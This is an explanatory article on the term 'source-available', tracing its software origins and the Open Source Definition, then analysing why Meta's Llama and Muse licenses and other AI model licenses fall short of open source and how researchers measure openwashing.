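# "Source-available" as a label for AI models that are called open source

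## What does "source-available" mean in software?

Source-available software has source code that people can read, but its license withholds some of the rights that open source requires. The term goes back at least to 2004, and it spread after 2018, when several database companies tightened their licenses. Since 2023, writers have also applied it to AI models that people can download only on restrictive terms, above all Meta's Llama. Most of the vocabulary used to argue about those models comes from software, as does a standard of openness that dates from 1998.

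### Source code, licenses and the open-source standard

Programmers write software as source code, in a language that people can read. A compiler then translates it into object code, which a computer can run but a person can hardly follow. DoD ESI (2013), a software-purchasing program of the US Defense Department, compares source code to a blueprint. Someone with only the object code can run the software, but a programmer needs the source code to repair or change it.

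Having a program's source code does not give someone permission to copy, change or distribute it. Copyright reserves those rights to the author, and a license is the document in which the author grants some of them to others, on conditions. Running the program is treated differently in US law. The licensing lawyer Heather Meeker notes in *Source Available Scorecard* (2018) that the owner of a copy may run it on one machine without a license. A vendor who wanted to limit use therefore had to make the user agree to a contract by clicking "I accept". Cloud computing needs many copies of a program, which the one-machine exception does not cover, so a license can now restrict use at that scale without a click.

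The free software movement, which the programmer Richard Stallman founded in 1983, set out what a license should grant. Its GNU Project lists four freedoms: to run the program, to study and change its source code, to redistribute exact copies, and to distribute modified versions. People often regroup them as the freedoms to use, study, modify and share. The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* defines the freedom to use a program as the freedom to run it "for any purpose". Studying and changing the program requires access to its source code.

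The word "free" confused people, who took it to mean free of charge, and in 1998 some of the movement's supporters began to say "open source" instead. They formed the Open Source Initiative (OSI), a US nonprofit that maintains the Open Source Definition (OSD) and approves licenses under it. *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) begins by cautioning that open source "doesn't just mean access to the source code," then lists ten criteria. A license must let people sell the software or give it away, change it, and pass the changes on. The source must come in the form a programmer would prefer for making changes, so deliberately scrambled code does not count. The rights must reach everyone who receives a copy, with no further agreement to sign. Other criteria rule out narrower restrictions, such as a license that holds only while the program stays inside one particular product.

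Criteria 5 and 6 matter most in disputes over source-available licenses. Under criterion 5, a license "must not discriminate against any person or group of persons." The OSI reasons that open source benefits most when the widest variety of people can contribute, so no license may lock anyone out. Even for export controls, a license may warn users that the laws exist and remind them to obey, but it may not include the restrictions in its own terms.

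Criterion 6 applies the same rule to purposes. A license must not stop anyone from using the program "in a specific field of endeavor", and the OSI's two examples are business and genetic research. According to the annotation, the main aim was to prohibit license traps that keep open source out of commercial use. Neither criterion has an exception for powerful competitors or harmful uses, so a license fails even if it excludes only the largest cloud companies or forbids only weapons research.

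### A broad sense and a narrow one

In the broad sense, "source-available" describes any software whose source code people can read. A programmer's blog post, *Source Available vs Open Source vs Free Software* (2006), uses the term this way and treats open-source software as one kind of source-available software. In the narrow sense, the term covers only software whose source code people can read but whose license does not meet the Open Source Definition (OSD).

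Calling software "source-available" is a criticism only in the narrow sense, which excludes open-source software. In the broad sense, the term also covers open-source software such as the Linux kernel, so a critic who applies it to a product hasn't disputed the claim that the product is open source.

Even in the narrow sense, "source-available" covers licenses with very different terms. In 2016 the file-storage company Mega published the code of its client programs under a license that permitted only review and commentary. Other licenses let people run, change and redistribute the code for almost any purpose except competing with its author. The label means that some of the rights that open-source licenses grant are missing, but a reader has to check the license to find out which ones.

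### The practice, and then the word

Companies were showing source code on restrictive terms well before the phrase "source-available" caught on. In February 1999, Sun Microsystems released the source code of its Java 2 platform under a Community Source License. Clark (1999) reported in *Sun Releases Java 2 Source Code* that programmers could work with the code for free and owed royalties only when they shipped a product. Before that, they had paid a steep fee to see the code.

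In May 2001, Microsoft named its version "Shared Source." Mundie (2001), in *Prepared Text of Remarks by Craig Mundie, Microsoft Senior Vice President*, presented it as a way to show code to customers and partners while Microsoft kept its intellectual property. By then, Microsoft Research had licensed Windows source code to more than 100 academic institutions, and over 1,000 large US customers could obtain it at no charge. Mundie said, in the text carried by Linux Today, "Shared Source is not Open Source." The brand later included five standard licenses. The OSI approved two of them in October 2007, while the strictest of the others let developers read the code for reference but not change or distribute it.

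SugarCRM, which made software for managing customer relationships, was more troublesome to the OSI because it did use the words "open source". Its license was the OSI-approved Mozilla Public License with an added requirement to display the company's badge in the user interface. In June 2007 the OSI's president, Tiemann, announced in *Will The Real Open Source CRM Please Stand Up?* (Tiemann, 2007) that the OSI would start standing up to companies that abused the term. Tiemann recalled that until 2006 a case had come up every two or three months, and a polite letter, usually from the OSI's Russ Nelson, had settled it. Now vendors were replying that they had as much right as the OSI to define the term, or that their licenses met the definition and the OSI's board was being obtuse.

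Tiemann asked everyone to reserve "open source" for software under an OSI-approved license, and told vendors who wanted other terms to pick another name, "as Microsoft has done with Shared Source." By November he was attacking that name too, saying it diluted the open-source message. eWeek's *Open-Source Business Models a Sweet Fit for Web 2.0, SugarCRM says* reported that SugarCRM's chief, John Roberts, had defended the company's license as one based on Mozilla's that had caused no trouble. SugarCRM nevertheless changed its license, and version 5.0 was the first released under the GNU General Public License, which the OSI approves, according to Internet News' *SugarCRM 5 Pulling Against Closed Source CRM*.

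Tiemann's post never uses the phrase "source-available", although Nelson, who wrote those polite letters, had already proposed it. On 7 November 2004, a participant in an OSI mailing list argued that there was room for another definition of open source. Nelson (2004), in *Definition of open source*, replied that there was also room for another name, "Source-Available Software", for code that anyone can get but whose license may limit redistribution. Nelson added, "But you don't get to redefine 'Open Source'", a contrast that puts this use of the term close to the narrow sense. The message is an early documented use, but it doesn't prove that Nelson coined the term. The 2006 blogger who hoped to popularize "Source Available" as a new term acknowledged that somebody might already have proposed it, and Nelson had done so about twenty months earlier.

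The US Defense Department faced the same lack of a term as a software buyer. Its memorandum *Software Development and Open Source Software* (2022) defines open source software by what users may do with the code, including modifying and redistributing it. The department's open source FAQ, in a copy archived in July 2018, includes the question of whether there is a name for code that users can read but that doesn't come with those rights. Writers now commonly cite that entry for the narrow sense of "source-available". Meeker, in an article first published in December 2018, found the term "awkward" but probably the most accurate and widely used one. According to Meeker, lawyers had drafted such licenses for decades and mostly called them source code licenses.

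### Four restrictive licenses

The Commons Clause, which set off the wave of 2018, is a paragraph that a company adds to an existing open-source license. It removes the right to sell the software, including by charging for a hosted service that consists largely of it. A business may still run the software for its own purposes, so the clause is milder than a ban on commercial use. Meeker, who coordinated its drafting, says the resulting license is not open source because the OSD does not allow restrictions on the scope of use.

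The Business Source License, which the database company MariaDB introduced in 2016, lets people read, change and test the code but requires a commercial license to run it in production. After a set period, four years by default, each version moves to an open-source license. In November 2023, Sentry, which sells error-tracking software, published a similar but simpler license, the Functional Source License. It permits production use and forbids only uses that compete with the vendor, and each version becomes open source after two years.

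The Server Side Public License (SSPL) is hard to classify. MongoDB, another database company, wrote it by modifying the GNU Affero General Public License (AGPL), an OSI-approved license under which anyone who offers a modified program over a network must offer its users the modified source. Under the SSPL, anyone who offers the program to others as a service must publish the code of the whole service, including everything a user would need to run a copy of it. Meeker holds that the SSPL is technically not a source-available license, because its text does not forbid any use. To comply, though, a cloud company would have to publish the code of its own hosting system, and few would do so. MongoDB submitted the license to the OSI and withdrew it once it was clear that it would be rejected. The SSPL therefore counts as source-available if the narrow sense is defined by a lack of OSI approval,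 but not if it requires an express restriction.

### The argument over hosted copies

The companies behind these licenses object that a cloud provider can take an open-source database, run it on its own servers and rent out access without owing the developers anything. In January 2021 Elastic, the maker of the search engine Elasticsearch, adopted the SSPL to stop Amazon from doing this, as the lawyer Kyle Mitchell related at the time. Sentry's essay *The Historical Case for Fair Source* argues more generally that a business depends on the exclusive right to make money from its code, which an open-source license gives up. It notes that open source dominates shared infrastructure but is rare in products that companies sell to end users. Google gives away Kubernetes, its system for running software across many machines, but keeps its search engine's code private. On this view, the realistic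 alternative to a restrictive license is closed code.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) responded to Elastic in *The SSPL is Not an Open Source License*, which classes the SSPL as a "fauxpen" license. Such licenses let users view the code but withhold other rights, such as use in any field of endeavor, while the vendor still describes the product as open. Mitchell (2021), in *Righteous, Expedient, Wrong*, thought the OSI's criticism of Elastic failed. On delayed licenses, Sentry's essay quotes Thierry Carrez, the OSI's vice-chair, who imagined users stuck with a buggy two-year-old version because that is the open-source one. The essay calls this a straw man because users are meant to run the current version, and the delayed release protects them if the vendor fails or acts against their interests. Tiemann had addressed the business argument more directly in 2007. He said that if no company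 could survive on an approved license, the OSI should take the blame and study the failure as a bug, but that the difficulty gave nobody a right to the name "open source".

Sentry reports that more than 10,000 organizations run its software themselves and that it has $100 million in annual recurring revenue. A company can therefore prosper on restrictive terms, though Sentry might also have prospered on open ones. The dispute over money barely affects how these licenses are classified, because Sentry concedes in its essay that non-compete licenses are not open source.

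The remaining disagreement is about tone. DeVault (2022) argues in *The phrase "open source" (still) matters* that "source available" is an honest name and that a developer who uses it does nothing wrong. Vendors tend to think the label undersells them. Keygen, a software-licensing company, objects that it conveys only a right to read the code. Keygen prefers "fair source", the label that Sentry promotes, because it also conveys rights to use, modify and redistribute.

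### Redis, out and back

Redis is a database that keeps its data in memory so other programs can fetch it quickly. In August 2018 the company behind it, then called Redis Labs, moved some of its add-on modules from the AGPL to the permissive Apache license plus the Commons Clause. It later wrote the Redis Source Available License for these modules. The core database stayed open source until March 2024, when the company began offering new versions under either that license or the SSPL.

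At least two vendors that had said they needed to abandon open-source licenses later returned to them. Elasticsearch returned from the SSPL in 2024, and Redis 8.0 came out under the AGPL on 1 May 2025, with search, JSON and time-series features added to the core under the same license. In *Redis is open source again*, Willison (2025) quotes the database's creator, Salvatore Sanfilippo, who had rejoined the company five months earlier and found that it had long been discussing the switch. Sanfilippo wanted a new feature, Vector Sets, to be open source. Willison, a programmer, had followed that work with fascination but expected to use the feature rarely because of the "janky license".

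Anyone could read the Redis code throughout, so it was always source-available in the broad sense. The core was source-available in the narrow sense for about fourteen months, solely because of its license terms during that period.

### The parts of an AI model

Someone who downloads an AI model gets mainly its weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that determine the model's output. A program called the training code, rather than a programmer, sets these numbers by running the model on a huge body of examples, the training data, and repeatedly adjusting the weights to reduce its errors. A second, much smaller program loads the finished weights and runs them. An AI model therefore does not divide into source code and object code the way Redis does, and people disagree about whether weights count as source at all. A developer can publish the weights, the training data or either program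 without the others, and can put each under a different license. Meta, for example, offers the Llama weights under a custom license. Someone who has only the weights can run the model and train it further on new examples, but cannot inspect the data it learned from or repeat the original training.

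## Which terms keep the Llama licenses from being open source?

Each version of Llama has its own license, and Meta has changed the terms several times. The first model, released in February 2023, was for research only, according to SK Telecom's *Llama 2 Community License Guide*. Since Llama 2, released that July, Meta has used what it calls a community license, which lets most companies use the model commercially. The *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024), which is typical, grants a worldwide, royalty-free right to use, copy, change and redistribute the weights and accompanying code, subject to conditions.

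The Open Source Initiative wrote the Open Source Definition for software, but the definition's criteria concern what a license permits, so they can be applied to the Llama licenses' conditions whether or not model weights count as software.

| Restriction | Versions | OSD criterion it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Research use only | Llama 1 | 6 (fields of endeavor) |
| Separate license for companies with more than 700 million monthly users | Llama 2 onward | 5 (persons or groups), 7 (no additional license) |
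| Binding acceptable use policy | Llama 2 onward | 6 |
| No use of outputs to improve other language models | Llama 2 and 3 | 6 |
| "Llama" at the start of the name of a model trained on outputs | Llama 3.1 onward | None clearly |
| "Built with Llama" notice | Llama 3 onward | None clearly |
| No multimodal models for licensees based in the EU | Llama 3.2 onward | 5 |

### The 700-million-user threshold

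A company needs Meta's separate permission if its products had more than 700 million monthly active users in the calendar month before the version's release date. Meta may refuse "in its sole discretion", and the company has no rights under the license until Meta agrees. The users of affiliated companies count toward the total. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, customers who own a device also count, so a phone maker can reach the threshold just as a social network can.

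Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* has the same test. Meta released Llama 4 on April 5, 2025, so the test counts only a firm's monthly users in March 2025. A firm that had 800 million users that month needs Meta's permission to use Llama 4, even if it shrinks to 600 million a year later.

A firm that had 650 million users in March 2025 and passed 700 million in 2026 keeps its ordinary Llama 4 license however large it grows. A startup founded after the release can't exceed the Llama 4 threshold either, because it had no users in March 2025. Growth matters only if Meta releases another version on the same terms. That version would have its own date, and the firm, now above 700 million users, would have to ask Meta for a license.

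Summaries tend to leave out the date. SK Telecom, for instance, tells readers that services with 700 million or more monthly users require a separate license. On that reading, the firm that grew from 650 million would lose its rights in the middle of using the model. (A firm with exactly 700 million would need permission too, although the license says "greater than".)

The threshold does not apply to anyone who receives Llama inside a finished product from another licensee. A firm with 800 million monthly users could therefore buy an office assistant that a smaller company had built on Llama 4, but it could not build the same assistant itself.

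The monthly-user threshold is based on a month before each version's release, so the few companies it excludes were fixed on release day. Excluding even a few conflicts with criterion 5 of the Open Source Definition, which bars discrimination against any person or group. The threshold also conflicts with criterion 7 because the largest companies need an additional license.

### The acceptable use policy

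Each community license incorporates an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses. A user who breaks the policy therefore breaks the license, and Meta may then terminate the license and require the user to delete the model.

Some of the forbidden uses are already crimes, but others are ordinary work. In Meta's example, an electric company that manages the grid for the city of Burlington may not use Llama to help operate it, because the grid is critical infrastructure. Government certification as an infrastructure operator does not lift the ban, though the company may use Llama for tasks unrelated to operating the grid. Running a power grid is a field of endeavor, so the policy fails criterion 6 even if every restriction in it is sensible.

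The same clause of the license also requires that use of Llama comply with applicable law, "including trade compliance laws and regulations". That arguably writes export controls into the license itself, which the OSI's annotation to criterion 5 rules out. Nobody's judgment of Llama depends on this point, but it shows that the standard leaves little room for conditions most companies would consider routine.

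### Using outputs to train other models

Developers often train one model on text generated by another, because a strong model can produce thousands of worked examples cheaply. Meta's rule on this practice has changed, so descriptions of "the Llama license" that omit the change are wrong for about half the versions.

The Llama 2 license, as Meta published it on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, forbids using the model or its outputs "to improve any other large language model" except Llama 2 and its derivatives. The Llama 3 license kept the ban but updated the exception to name Llama 3, as the comparison in *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024) shows. Meta dropped the ban with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Since then, developers have been free to train other models on Llama's outputs, but any such model they distribute must have a name beginning with "Llama".

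Meta's FAQ describes the old ban too broadly. It says that Llama 2 and 3 may not be used to train any other AI model, "LLM or otherwise", but the license text mentions only large language models. For example, the FAQ rules out using Llama 2 to label photo captions and then training a small image classifier on the labels, which the license does not prohibit.

The ban failed criterion 6 because it prohibited a particular use, improving a competing language model. It also applied to the model's output, which open-source licenses generally don't restrict. A word processor's license, for example, doesn't limit who may publish letters written with it.

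### Names and notices

Under the current rule, a developer who uses Llama 3.1 to generate a dataset, trains a new model on it and releases that model must give it a name that begins with "Llama", such as "Llama Xxxx", the example in Meta's FAQ. This applies even if the new model contains no Llama weights, but not if the developer keeps the model private. The rule would be hard to follow if other companies adopted it too, because a model trained on the outputs of two such systems would need a name that began with both of theirs.

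Anyone who distributes Llama or a product that contains it must also include a copy of the license and "prominently display" the words "Built with Llama" on a website, user interface, blog post, about page or documentation. Meta accepts a mention in the first few sentences of an about page, but not one in a footnote or on the last page of a four-page article.

Neither duty clearly violates the OSD. Criterion 4 lets a license require modified software to carry a different name from the original, and no criterion addresses a requirement to reuse the original name. The notice duty has a precedent in the Common Public Attribution License, which the OSI approved in 2007 and which requires users to display the original developer's name on screen. SugarCRM's similar badge requirement had already been controversial, so people in the field have long disagreed about how much advertising an open-source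 license can require. If these duties were the only unusual terms in the Llama license, its open-source status would be debatable.

### A firm in Berlin

The Llama 4 license grants worldwide rights and names Meta's Irish subsidiary as the licensor for customers in Europe, but the acceptable use policy withdraws some of those rights in the EU. In the copy kept by ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalog of license texts, the rights to Llama 4's multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text) "are not being granted" to individuals domiciled in the EU or companies with their principal place of business there. A software company based in Berlin, for example, would not receive the right to build a product that reads images with Llama 4.

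The Berlin company can't avoid this exclusion by choosing another Llama 4 model. Meta released two, Scout and Maverick, and *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) describes both as natively multimodal. Using only text wouldn't help either, since the exclusion applies to the model regardless of the task. The company may still be an end user of somebody else's product that contains Llama 4, and it may build on an older text-only version such as Llama 3.1.

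Meta's FAQ explains how the rule applies to companies that operate both inside and outside the EU. A US company may have developers in its Berlin office work on Llama 4 and may sell the resulting product across the EU, but those developers are not allowed to use the model for their own hobby projects. If a company based in Berlin has a US affiliate, the affiliate may build with the model, but the Berlin company is not allowed to take part in the development or distribution.

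The EU clause is the clearest failure of criterion 5 in any Llama license because it excludes people for where they live, whereas the user threshold depends on how many users a company has attracted. Many suspect that Meta added the clause because of the EU's AI Act, but the criterion has no exception for legal caution.

### The verdicts and Meta's defense

Within days of Llama 2's release in July 2023, the OSI welcomed the wider access but said the license was not open source, because it restricted commercial use for some users and forbade certain purposes. In January 2025 the Free Software Foundation judged the Llama 3.1 license nonfree, chiefly because it denies users the freedom to run the program for any purpose. The next month, the OSI said the Llama 3.x licenses were not open source either, and also objected to the exclusion of EU users. The OSAI Index (2025), a European ranking of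 AI models by openness, lists the Llama 4 license as one that the OSI does not recognize.

Meta has called Llama open source since Llama 2. On the day Llama 2 was released, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that open source drives innovation because it lets many more developers build with new technology (Fortune, 2023). In an open letter that accompanied Llama 3.1, he compared Llama to Linux and emphasized that developers could train the model further on their own data, run it where they liked and avoid depending on a single vendor. Most developers do get these benefits of open source, but providing them is not enough to meet the OSD.

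The company's lawyers seem to have been more careful. Meta's FAQ includes the question "Are Llama models open source?", and Meta does not answer yes. It says that Llama has "a bespoke commercial license" that balances open access with protections against misuse, and that the company believes in a responsible approach to releasing AI.

Misuse is a serious reason for the acceptable use policy. Meta cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them, and a license that it can terminate gives it at least a legal claim against an identifiable company that does harm with the model. That claim is much less useful against anonymous criminals, who won't read the license, and the people most likely to obey are those like the grid operator in Burlington. The OSI replied on different grounds in 2023, saying that open source means developers and users can decide for themselves how and where to use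 a technology without having to deal with another party. Even if Meta's caution is justified, its system is close to the reverse, since people whose use the policy forbids may email Meta, which considers requests "on a case-by-case basis".

The user threshold is much harder to defend as a protection against misuse, since a company with 800 million users is no more likely to build a weapon than one with 650 million. In its FAQ, Meta explains how to count monthly users but gives no reason for the limit. Fortune interpreted it as a move to lock out rivals and pointed out that it fit poorly with the altruistic tone of the announcement. The OSI said Meta was entitled to limit competitive use, but that doing so meant the license was not open source. Tiemann had told the software vendors the same thing in 2007.

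### After Llama

Meta's next family of models, Muse, began with Muse Spark, which was closed when it appeared in April 2026. Zuckerberg promised that the family would include "new open source models" (Ars Technica, *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark*, 2026).

On August 10, 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model small enough to run on a well-equipped personal computer. Meta's model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, lists the license as Apache 2.0, which the OSI approves and which has no user threshold, list of forbidden uses or rule about outputs. The firm with 800 million users, the Berlin company and the grid operator could all use the model under that license. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, welcomed the "clean" license as an improvement on Llama's "janky" ones. However, Baseten, which hosts models, describes the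 Apache permissions as "subject to its terms and usage policy". If Meta did bind users to a separate policy, the objection under criterion 6 would apply again.

Meta called Llama open source, though its license did not qualify. Muse Glimmer's license does qualify, and Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) calls the model open source, but Meta's developer site now uses the term "open-weight" for it.

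On October 15, about two months after Glimmer, Meta returned to a custom license with Muse Spark Open, a far larger model with 816 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says only that the new Muse Model License has "limited commercial terms", which let many developers use the model for free. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, finds that the license keeps most of the old terms. Products must display "Built with Muse", and users must accept an acceptable use policy. The conditions also extend to outputs and derivatives, so it's unclear whether developers can safely train other models on Muse Spark Open's outputs. The license allows internal research and internal applications.

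The size limit has changed most. According to Lambert, a company that deploys the model needs a separate license if its whole business makes more than $20 million a month, or $240 million a year. Sentry, with $100 million in annual recurring revenue, would be well under the limit. But many companies earn $240 million a year, and very few have ever had 700 million monthly users, so this limit is much stricter than Llama's.

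Lambert reports that other prominent open-model companies now set revenue thresholds too, so they can collect a share from firms that resell access to their models, and that the makers of Kimi, a Chinese model family, have tried a display requirement like Meta's. Lambert says almost no one complies with such requirements and expects Meta to pursue only egregious violations. The Chinese company DeepSeek loosened its terms instead. It released the weights of its V3 model in December 2024 under a custom license with a list of forbidden uses. Less than a month later, it released its reasoning model R1 under the MIT License, a short OSI-approved license that requires little more than a copyright notice.

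## Who calls AI models source-available, and what is at stake?

The organizations that objected most strongly when Meta called Llama open source did not use "source-available" in their complaints. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) wrote "not Open Source", and the Free Software Foundation wrote "nonfree". The technology press did use "source-available", at first as a correction.

### A corrected headline

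In July 2023 the news site Ars Technica reported the release of Llama 2 and called it "an open source AI model". It later changed the wording. The Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s new ‘open source’ AI isn’t so open after all* (2023), a list of press coverage, shows the headline with an "Updated" tag and the phrase "a source-available AI model".

Two more headlines on the list have the same date. One puts "open source" in quotation marks, and the other repeats Meta's description without qualification. Ars Technica used "source-available" in place of "open source", so it meant the narrow sense.

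In August 2024, Ars Technica reporter Benj Edwards wrote that the site typically called a model "open-weights" or "source-available" when it came with usage restrictions or without its training data. He gave Llama 3 and the image generator Flux as examples of models that fall short of open source. The opening of his story appears in TNN Support's *Debate over “open source AI” term brings new push to formalize definition*.

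For software, whether the label "source-available" applies depends only on the license. Under Edwards's rule, missing training data also matters, so the label could cover even DeepSeek's R1, which has an MIT License but whose training data DeepSeek did not publish.

The term also appears in advice for corporate buyers. State of AI, an anonymous site, classes Llama, models under DeepSeek's custom license, and pre-2026 versions of Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen as "source-available models with commercial restrictions". That grouping is too broad, since Alibaba released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0 in April 2025. The practical point is still sound, because many companies keep a list of licenses that staff may accept without asking, and a model under a custom license should go to the lawyers first.

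### The same complaint in other words

In 2023 the Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* described Llama 2 as "resources available to some users under some conditions". That is close to a definition of "source-available", but the statement doesn't use the term. The Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* doesn't use it either. It calls Llama proprietary and accuses Meta of "open washing", which means presenting a product as more open than its license or released components make it.

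The OSI had known of a neutral name since Nelson's 2004 message. The OSI may have passed over it because it wanted more from Meta than Tiemann had asked of software vendors, who could keep their licenses under another name. In its later Llama statement, the OSI asks readers to press Meta to change the license itself.

EleutherAI, a nonprofit that trains and releases its own models, applauded Llama 2's license in a post as Meta's most permissive yet, but said it was "extremely sad" that Meta kept spreading misinformation about the license. The post appears in The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMa 2 is not open source, says open source watchdog*.

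Stefano Maffulli, then the OSI's executive director, called Meta's labeling "extremely damaging" at a time when the European Commission and other authorities were backing "true open source technologies", Mobile World Live reported. Public support meant for open source could go to models that are not open source. Maffulli said that Google and Microsoft had stopped calling their models open source, but that talks with Meta had failed.

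"Source-available" has not become the usual replacement for "open source" in AI. The *AI Openness Report July 2026* from OpenUK, a British industry body for open technology, finds that usage has shifted from "open source" to "open weight".

### What openness can offer

The term "source-available" is also missing from *Open (For Business)*, an influential academic critique of Meta's claim by Widder, Whittaker and West (2023), who share the OSI's complaint about Llama 2. They put "open" in quotation marks and apply it to any system whose makers use the word, even when they consider the makers' claim "contested, shallow, and borderline dishonest". They give Meta's claim about Llama 2 as an example.

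An open AI system can offer transparency, reusability and extensibility. Transparency lets outsiders examine the code, documentation and data. Reusability means that other people have both the files and the legal permission to use them. Extensibility lets people build on a finished model, for instance by training it further for a particular job. A license can permit people to reuse and extend a model, but it can't make the model transparent if the developer keeps the training data secret.

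Widder and colleagues illustrate the range with Llama 2 and GPT-Neo, an older EleutherAI model. Developers could download the weights of both. Meta wrote its own license for Llama 2 and said little about the training data. EleutherAI released GPT-Neo under the MIT License, described how it trained the model, and used the Pile, a public dataset it had assembled from 22 smaller ones. An outsider could therefore search GPT-Neo's training data for a particular Wikipedia article, which was impossible with Llama 2.

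GPT-Neo was also far less capable. Its largest version has 2.7 billion parameters, while Llama 2's has 70 billion, so a developer choosing between them in 2023 had to give up either openness or quality.

In 2024 the same three researchers published a later version of the argument in *Nature*, titled *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*. They treat Llama 3 as a case of openwashing and call such systems "better understood as closed". "Closed" is a harsher label than "source-available", and it obscures a real difference. A small company can download Llama 3, alter it and run it on its own machines, but it can do none of this with a model that stays on the developer's servers.

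### What a perfect license would leave in place

If Meta had released Llama 2 under the MIT License, there would have been no user threshold or acceptable use policy, and the OSI would have had no complaint about the terms. Widder and colleagues argue that the distribution of power over AI would have stayed about the same, because the license was never the main obstacle to changing it.

Training a large model from scratch takes enormous computing power, which few companies own. Most developers train models on Nvidia's chips using Nvidia's proprietary software. Public datasets exist, but someone has to clean and combine them, and companies pay large numbers of workers to label data and rate a model's answers. A free license to the finished model gives a newcomer none of these resources, and no say in the decisions Meta made during training, such as what data to include.

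Running a model costs money too. One person can run a small model on a laptop, but a service with millions of users needs a data center, usually one owned by a large cloud company. Stanford researchers built Alpaca, a model small enough to run on a laptop, but still took down their public demonstration because of its cost and the model's false answers.

The company that gives the model away may gain the most. When outsiders improve a model built on Meta's design, Meta can bring the improvements into its own products. Widder and colleagues quote a leaked memo in which a Google engineer wrote that the leak of the first LLaMA had brought Meta "an entire planet's worth of free labor". Zuckerberg said on a 2023 earnings call that Meta can more easily fit outside developers' work into its systems because so many of them use PyTorch, Meta's free toolkit for building AI models.

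Google's Android is their most useful precedent, because its license was open. Google released the phone software as open source in 2007, and many developers began making apps for it. But in 2022 Britain's competition authority found that Google and Apple had an effective duopoly in mobile operating systems. The open license had increased competition among apps without making it easy to launch a rival to Android.

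### The case for downloadable models

The best reply is that people can gain a great deal from a model they couldn't build themselves. Nathan Lambert, then at Hugging Face, told Fortune in 2023 that Llama 2 was not fully open source but was "a far more open release" than the alternatives from other large companies. Dario Gil, IBM's head of research, criticized Meta for publishing too little about how it developed its models but still preferred them to "black box models", Mobile World Live reported. Ali Farhadi heads the Allen Institute for AI, which releases more about its own models than Meta does. He still praised Meta's models, and The Decoder quoted him as saying, "We love them, we celebrate them, we cherish them."

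Widder and colleagues accept part of this. They agree with the security researchers Bruce Schneier and Jim Waldo, whom they quote, that someone can customize an existing model on a mid-priced laptop in a few hours. But they call such products "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech" because they depend on large companies for the model and usually for the servers.

That comparison understates the value of a downloaded copy. A hospital that runs Llama on its own computers can keep patient records in the building. If it uses a cloud provider instead and the provider raises prices, it can move the same model to another one. It also keeps the model after the developer retires it. The hospital has these protections even if it can't train a rival to Llama, while a customer who reaches a model only through the developer's service has none of them.

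The evidence on competition is mixed. Toscano (2025), in *State of the Source at ATO 2025*, found that Qwen was the most common base for other models on Hugging Face, with about 2.5% of the site's models built on it. Qwen's developer, the Chinese company Alibaba, had overtaken Meta in a market that Meta once led. But Alibaba, like Meta, is a very large company, so Widder and colleagues' point about who can afford to train a model still holds. Their argument shows that a better license would not be enough to spread power over AI, though the license may still matter to the people who use the model.

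### Measuring openwashing

Researchers who accuse a company of openwashing are comparing what it claims with what it releases, so they need a way to grade the release. Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse, of Radboud University in the Netherlands, have done the most sustained work on this. In July 2023 they launched Opening Up ChatGPT, an openness index that grew to cover more than 50 models from over 25 providers (Dingemanse and Liesenfeld, 2025).

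Their 2024 study graded more than 40 language models and several image generators on fourteen dimensions, including training data, documentation and licensing. According to a summary by the blog Codex Americana (2026), they found many systems "open weight at best" and some "open in name only". Several providers seemed to avoid scientific documentation on purpose.

The European Open Source AI Index, which the pair introduced in February 2025, continues this work and lets readers compare models feature by feature. One comparison is between Llama and BloomZ, a model from an international research collaboration. BloomZ has documented code, several papers on its data and training, and some peer-reviewed publications. According to the Index, Llama has no source code documentation and a single preprint that "appears strategically vague" about the training data.

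BloomZ also shows why an openness score can't replace reading the license. It is much more transparent than Llama, but both are source-available in the narrow sense. BloomZ's developers released it under a Responsible AI License, which forbids a list of harmful uses and so fails criterion 6 of the OSD, as Llama's acceptable use policy does.

Toscano, a master's student at Duke University working under the OSI's mentorship, measured how developers use the word "open". Toscano searched Hugging Face for models tagged "open" or "open source" and collected the licenses of about 20,000. Around 23% used Apache 2.0. The largest group, which Toscano puts at about half in one place and nearly 60% in another, had no license. Toscano warns that the search results were noisy, and a missing license may be an oversight rather than a false claim. Still, users have no clear permission to redistribute an unlicensed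 model.

A model may be labeled open source but lack the license text. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, examined models labeled with the MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD licenses. These licenses permit almost any use as long as people pass on the license text and copyright notices, but people can't pass on the text if the developer left it out.

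The researchers began with the 1.9 million models on Hugging Face in August 2025. They kept models with at least one "like" and the models those were built on, then traced which datasets went into them and which programs on the code-sharing site GitHub loaded them. This gave 124,278 chains from dataset to model to application. In 28,724 of them, all three parts had one of the permissive labels. A scanner then searched the files for license texts and counted a text as present if it found at least 90% of it.

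| What the audit checked | Datasets | Models | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number with a permissive label | 1,015 | 4,077 | 16,408 |
| License text missing | 96.5% | 95.8% | – |
| License text and copyright notice both present | 2.3% | 3.2% | 74.2% |

The licenses are the same for the applications, so the contrast with them suggests that the habits of Hugging Face's users are to blame. Even when a model had both the license text and the notice, only 5.75% of the applications that used it kept the notice.

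Jewitt and colleagues call this "permissive washing" and argue that reuse without the required text may fall outside the license, which would leave only default copyright. That is a cautious reading, because a developer who selects "MIT" from a menu presumably means to grant the MIT License. The audit did not assess intent. It also left out custom licenses such as Llama's, so its figures aren't evidence against Meta. If anything, they complicate the comparison, because Meta supplies the full text of its restrictive license and a company's lawyers can at least read what it permits.

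### What European law exempts

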